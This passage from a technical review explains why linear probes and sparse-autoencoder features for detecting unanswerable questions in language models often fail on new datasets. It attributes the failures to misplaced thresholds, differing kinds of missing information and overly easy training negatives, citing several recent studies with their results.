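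They give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose reasoning texts share one fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and otherwise vary in many ways. The cue lies along a single direction, while the variation is spread over many. If the variation has a total size of 1 across 100 directions, its size along each is only about 0.1. A common sparsity penalty shrinks every value by a fixed amount, say 0.3, and sets anything smaller to zero. A cue of size 1 then keeps a value of 0.7, while almost all of the variation is removed. This simplifies how an SAE works, but it shows how training could favor cues even when the language model represents the whole concept.

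The test is very strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature. A raw probe for reasoning might well have failed it too. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread over many features, which their method would miss.

In their answerability study, Heindrich and colleagues tested for such cues only indirectly, by rewording instructions and using other datasets. They did not paraphrase questions or insert words into them to see what a feature responds to, so the cues behind particular failures remain unknown.

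### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that when a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, raw probes have a problem related to those described above for SAEs.

Take three concepts stored in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, and call their strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃. The three directions add up to zero, so they can't be read independently. A probe for concept 1 that ignores concept 2 has to count concept 3 negatively:

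score = z₁ − z₃

If concepts 1 and 3 never occur together in the training data, the probe can perfectly detect when z₁ is above 0.5. But on a new example with z₁ = 0.8 and z₃ = 0.6, the score is only 0.2, so the probe misses concept 1.

The vector still contains this information. If at most two concepts are present and none has a negative strength, the only mixture that produces this vector is 0.8 of the first concept and 0.6 of the third. Sparse coding finds such mixtures by solving a small optimization problem for each input. An SAE uses a fixed encoder instead, which is faster but may not work for combinations absent from its training data.

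Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested accuracy on new combinations of concepts, using artificial data with between 50 and 10,000 concepts. Sparse coding was about 97 percent accurate when given the true concept directions, regardless of the number of concepts. When it had to learn the directions from data, it still beat raw probes with up to 500 concepts (92 percent versus 83 percent) but fell behind with more. SAEs had learned substantially wrong directions, and replacing their encoder with sparse coding did not help. The main obstacle is therefore learning the right directions, which nobody can yet do reliably at the scale of a language model.

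They also tried sparse coding on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, where it averaged 95.8 percent accuracy across eight text-classification datasets, compared with 95.6 for probes on raw activations and 94.6 for an SAE. These tests used familiar data, because there is no public dataset of ordinary text that holds back known combinations of concepts.

This could explain why the raw probes for answerability were so unstable. SQuAD never pairs an unanswerable question with an invented actor or an undefined variable, so the other datasets contain combinations that the probes had not seen. But those datasets differ from SQuAD in many other ways, and Heindrich and colleagues did not try sparse coding. To test the explanation, researchers would need training data that includes every topic and every reason a question can be unanswerable, with only certain pairings of topic and reason held back for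 testing.

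## Why answerability probes fail to transfer

Later work on answerability points to three other reasons why a probe can fail on new data. Its threshold may be in the wrong place, the new questions may lack an answer for a different reason, or the negative examples in its training data may have been too easy. All three lower accuracy, so the accuracy figures in the 2025 study don't show which, if any, applied. Nobody appears to have rerun the study to separate them, so applying these explanations to it means inferring from other experiments.

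### A threshold in the wrong place

Suppose a probe gives higher scores to questions that seem answerable, and classifies everything above 0 as answerable. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | −4, −3, −2, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 88% | 0.94 |
| New dataset | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 6, 8, 9, 10 | 50% | 0.94 |

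Every score is 5 points higher on the new dataset, perhaps because its passages are longer. All eight questions now score above 0, so the probe classifies them all as answerable and gets four right. But their order is the same. The answerable question scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of an answerable and an unanswerable question, so the AUROC is 15/16 on both datasets. Moving the threshold from 0 to 5 brings accuracy back to 88 percent.

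A misplaced threshold could explain some of the transfer failures in the 2025 study, because Heindrich and colleagues fitted each feature's slope and intercept on SQuAD and kept both for the other datasets. A feature with near-random accuracy on BoolQ might still have ranked the questions well by answerability. But one of their results suggests that the threshold is not the whole explanation. When they searched each dataset with its own labels, which also resets the threshold, the good features at layer 20 for BoolQ, Equation and Celebrity were not the ones from the SQuAD search. If the SQuAD features had only needed a new threshold, we might expect some of them to reappear.

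Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) had given reason to expect good transfer in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They trained linear classifiers on the last layer of three older language models and reported that a classifier trained on one dataset could also detect unanswerable questions in others. Besides SQuAD, they used Natural Questions, which has real Google queries, and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. To create unanswerable examples from these two, they replaced a paragraph containing the answer with another close in meaning to the question.

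Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, compared this kind of classifier with a simpler method. They used the chat models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, the same three datasets, and RepLiQA, which has questions about fictional documents. Their method subtracts one average from another:

direction = mean activation on unanswerable questions − mean activation on answerable questions

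They computed this difference at every layer, for each of the few tokens between the user's prompt and the model's reply. The prompt included an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. They added each resulting direction to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the odds of a reply starting with "un". They score a new question by how far its activation lies along this direction. Because the method has no weights to fit, it has less room than a trained classifier to exploit the peculiarities of one dataset.

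Lavi and colleagues measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions that each method detects. On familiar data, the trained classifier had slightly higher recall, averaging 87.0 percent for Llama and 86.4 percent for Gemma, compared with 83.6 and 81.9 percent for the direction. On unseen datasets, the classifier's recall fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points and the direction's by 7.4.

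Recall can be misleading, because a probe that labels everything unanswerable has perfect recall. In the version published at the EACL conference, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) found that the direction from SQuAD detected 97.9 percent of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions in Llama, but its macro F1 was only 48.6 out of 100, because it also labeled most of the answerable ones unanswerable. When they chose a new threshold using labeled MuSiQue examples, recall fell to 76.7 percent and F1 rose to 77.0, almost the same as for MuSiQue's own direction. Similarly, the direction from MuSiQue had an F1 of 51.0 on SQuAD with its old threshold and 82.5 with a new one, while SQuAD's own direction scored 82.7.

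With new thresholds, transferred directions were on average only 2.6 points worse than directions from the dataset itself. However, Lavi and colleagues recalibrated only the directions, not the trained classifier. The classifier trained on SQuAD showed the same pattern on MuSiQue, with 96.2 percent recall and an F1 of 53.8, so a new threshold might have helped it too. The results are strong evidence that one direction can work across these datasets, but its advantage over trained classifiers is probably smaller than reported.

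They cite the 2025 study as an example of inconsistent generalization but did not test any SAE features. A 1-sparse SAE probe also relies on a single fixed direction, so a new threshold might help it in the same way. But its direction comes from an SAE trained without the labels, so it may simply separate the questions less well.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, found a similar contrast using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on SQuAD, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue. A difference-of-means direction was 82.5 percent accurate on familiar data and 80.2 percent on unfamiliar data. When they trained the model to judge answerability by fitting a small addition to its weights, it was 91.2 percent accurate on familiar data but 68.9 percent on unfamiliar data. Asking the original model whether the passage was sufficient gave 71.3 percent accuracy.

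This comparison also favored the direction, because Luo and colleagues moved its threshold to the median score on each new dataset while the trained models kept their old decision rule. Using the median requires no labels, but it works only because exactly half of the questions were unanswerable. In a separate experiment on reasoning tasks, the researchers recalibrated a model trained to abstain and gained 6 to 8 points. They concluded that most of the transfer gap in that experiment came from the decision rule rather than from what the model represented.

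Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) report an even more extreme case in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They trained raw probes on several datasets and tested them on one they had left out. With thresholds set on the training datasets, the probes for two models labeled 94 to 99 percent of mathematics questions unanswerable, but none of the SQuAD questions. Yet in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, the probes ranked questions by answerability better than chance.

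### Different reasons for having no answer

A new threshold cannot help if the probe puts the questions in the wrong order. Kamiński and colleagues therefore used AUROC to study whether probes transfer between different kinds of unanswerable questions. They chose two datasets for each of three kinds:

- Mathematics problems that omit a necessary quantity (SUM and UMWP)
- Questions about a passage that does not contain the answer (SQuAD and MuSiQue)
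- Questions that nobody can answer, such as whether we invented mathematics or discovered it (SelfAware and KUQ)

They trained raw probes on the last token of the prompt in six open models with between 8 and 31 billion parameters. The probes worked well on familiar data, with an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 depending on the model. The results on other datasets depended on how similar the missing information was:

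| Transfer | Range of AUROC across models |
|---|---|
| Between the two mathematics datasets | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Between SQuAD and MuSiQue | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Between mathematics and SQuAD | 0.38 to 0.94 |
| Between mathematics and MuSiQue | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| From SelfAware to SUM | 0.46 to 0.57 |

An AUROC of 0.17 is much worse than guessing and means the probe usually ranked the questions backwards. But the wide ranges between mathematics and passages depend partly on the choice of layer. Kamiński and colleagues read each model at the layer where probes did best on familiar data. When they chose this layer using only four of the datasets, probes transferred between mathematics and passages with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.94. When they also used KUQ and MuSiQue, the chosen layer changed in three of the six models, and the lowest scores dropped well below chance. The same model can therefore seem to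 have one general signal or several separate ones, depending on which layer researchers probe.

Another possible explanation for the poor transfer from SelfAware is that its answerable and unanswerable questions differ in vocabulary, because the answerable ones come from trivia datasets and the unanswerable ones were collected separately. A classifier using only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware and did equally well on KUQ. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word frequencies could predict, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They concluded that it remains "unresolved" whether models represent questions nobody can answer separately from questions with missing information.

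Lavi and colleagues had also tested their directions on other kinds of questions. With new thresholds, the F1 was 71 to 79 on SelfAware but only 59 to 62 on CREPE, a set of questions that contain false assumptions. Since the thresholds were new, they are unlikely to explain the low scores on CREPE.

The Equation dataset most resembles the mathematics problems here, so moving from SQuAD to Equation means moving from information missing in a passage to information missing in the question itself. Kamiński and colleagues found that this kind of transfer depends strongly on the model and layer. That fits the 2025 results on Equation, which were much better at layer 31 than at layer 20. However, Equation consists of bare formulas instead of word problems, and Kamiński and colleagues did not test Gemma 2.

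Celebrity does not fit any of the three kinds, because a good feature for it has to distinguish between people the model has learned about and people it has not.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found SAE features that distinguish entities a model knows from those it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. This is a better basis for labels than fame, which Heindrich and colleagues used. Ferrando and colleagues then looked for features in the *Gemma Scope* SAEs that were active much more often on one group than on the other. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men", and another to LeBron James and "12 Angry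 Men".

These features work across all four types of name, but Ferrando and colleagues selected them for this by ranking each feature by its worst result among the four types. Tests with other names provide better evidence of generalization. The features for unknown names were more active on 283 song titles from after the models' training data ended. Artificially increasing the "unknown" feature also made the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse almost all questions about the four types, so the feature affects what the model does.

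This makes it less likely that Celebrity was difficult because SAEs lack suitable features. The SQuAD search probably ranked them too low, as Heindrich and colleagues suspected. Heindrich and colleagues also read their features at the end of the whole prompt, whereas Ferrando and colleagues read these features at the last token of the name. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues also tested features just before the model's answer. They found one that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.73 and also responded to phrases such as "for reasons unknown" in ordinary text. Predicting wrong answers is a different task from recognizing known names, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the signal may be weaker or more spread out by the end of the prompt.

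### Negatives that are too easy

Even if the new questions are unanswerable for the same reason as the training questions, a probe may have learned to rely on the wrong difference between answerable and unanswerable examples. Researchers can create an unanswerable example by asking a question that the passage almost answers, attaching an unrelated passage, or deleting the passage. A probe can recognize an unrelated or missing passage without checking for the answer.

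Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, tested the effect of deleting passages by training two linear probes on the same questions, labels and answerable examples. The unanswerable questions kept their original passages in one probe's training data and had blank passages in the other's. They then calibrated both probes on the same labeled examples, all with passages, and tested them on new examples. Calibration turns a probe's scores into probabilities, which can correct a misplaced threshold but does not change the order of that probe's scores.

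On SQuAD, training the probes with blank passages lowered their AUROC from 0.947 to 0.923 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.934 to 0.904 for Gemma-2-9B-it, the chat model in the 2025 study. The drops on RepLiQA were smaller for both models. These probes ranked questions less well, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Deleting a passage also makes the prompt much shorter, so the experiment does not show whether the probes relied on the missing text or the prompt's length.

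The effect is modest and does not hold for every method. Zhang and colleagues got slightly better probability estimates from training with blank passages in some comparisons with difference-of-means directions or at the final layer. RepLiQA is also a questionable test, because a classifier given only the word counts of the question and passage averaged 95 percent accuracy across the two classes, and it also did better after training with the original passages. Simple text classifiers were close to chance on SQuAD, so the SQuAD results are better evidence of what the language model represents.

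Threshold problems and easy negatives can also occur together. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to distinguish a short scenario that included the answer from the same scenario without it, then tested whether they could distinguish the answer from an added irrelevant sentence. The probes ranked the two versions of each scenario almost perfectly, but with the training threshold the Gemma probe was only 59 percent accurate, averaged over the two classes. A new threshold raised this to 92 percent. Training with irrelevant sentences as negatives gave 94 percent after the same correction, a difference that could be due to chance.

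Luo and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the negatives in the test data. A direction they had computed from a reasoning task, where the negatives contained unrelated text, separated original from replaced documents in BoolQ and RepLiQA with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00. They then made harder negatives from RepLiQA by deleting only the sentence with the answer, and the AUROC fell to between 0.56 and 0.68. The direction mostly detected whether the text was relevant, which is much easier than detecting whether it contained the answer.

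In the smallest model they tested this way, with 1.5 billion parameters, transfer also worked much better from SQuAD to RepLiQA than the reverse. A direction from RepLiQA had an AUROC of 0.999 on its own dataset but 0.552 on SQuAD, while a direction from SQuAD reached 0.941 on RepLiQA. The gap was much smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model (0.913 and 0.961), so larger models may represent answerability more uniformly.

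Easy negatives could help explain why probes trained on BoolQ did so badly on other datasets in the 2025 study. BoolQ's negatives pair questions with mismatched passages, so a probe could learn to detect the difference in topic. That would be of little use on SQuAD, where the passage and question are usually about the same topic. The comparison with Zhang and colleagues' work is not exact, because they deleted passages instead of mismatching them, and because Heindrich and colleagues describe the combined BoolQ examples as similar to each other.

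Easy negatives also don't explain why features from SQuAD did badly on BoolQ, since obvious mismatches should, if anything, have made BoolQ easier. But BoolQ's yes-or-no questions differ in form from SQuAD's, which might have shifted all the scores.
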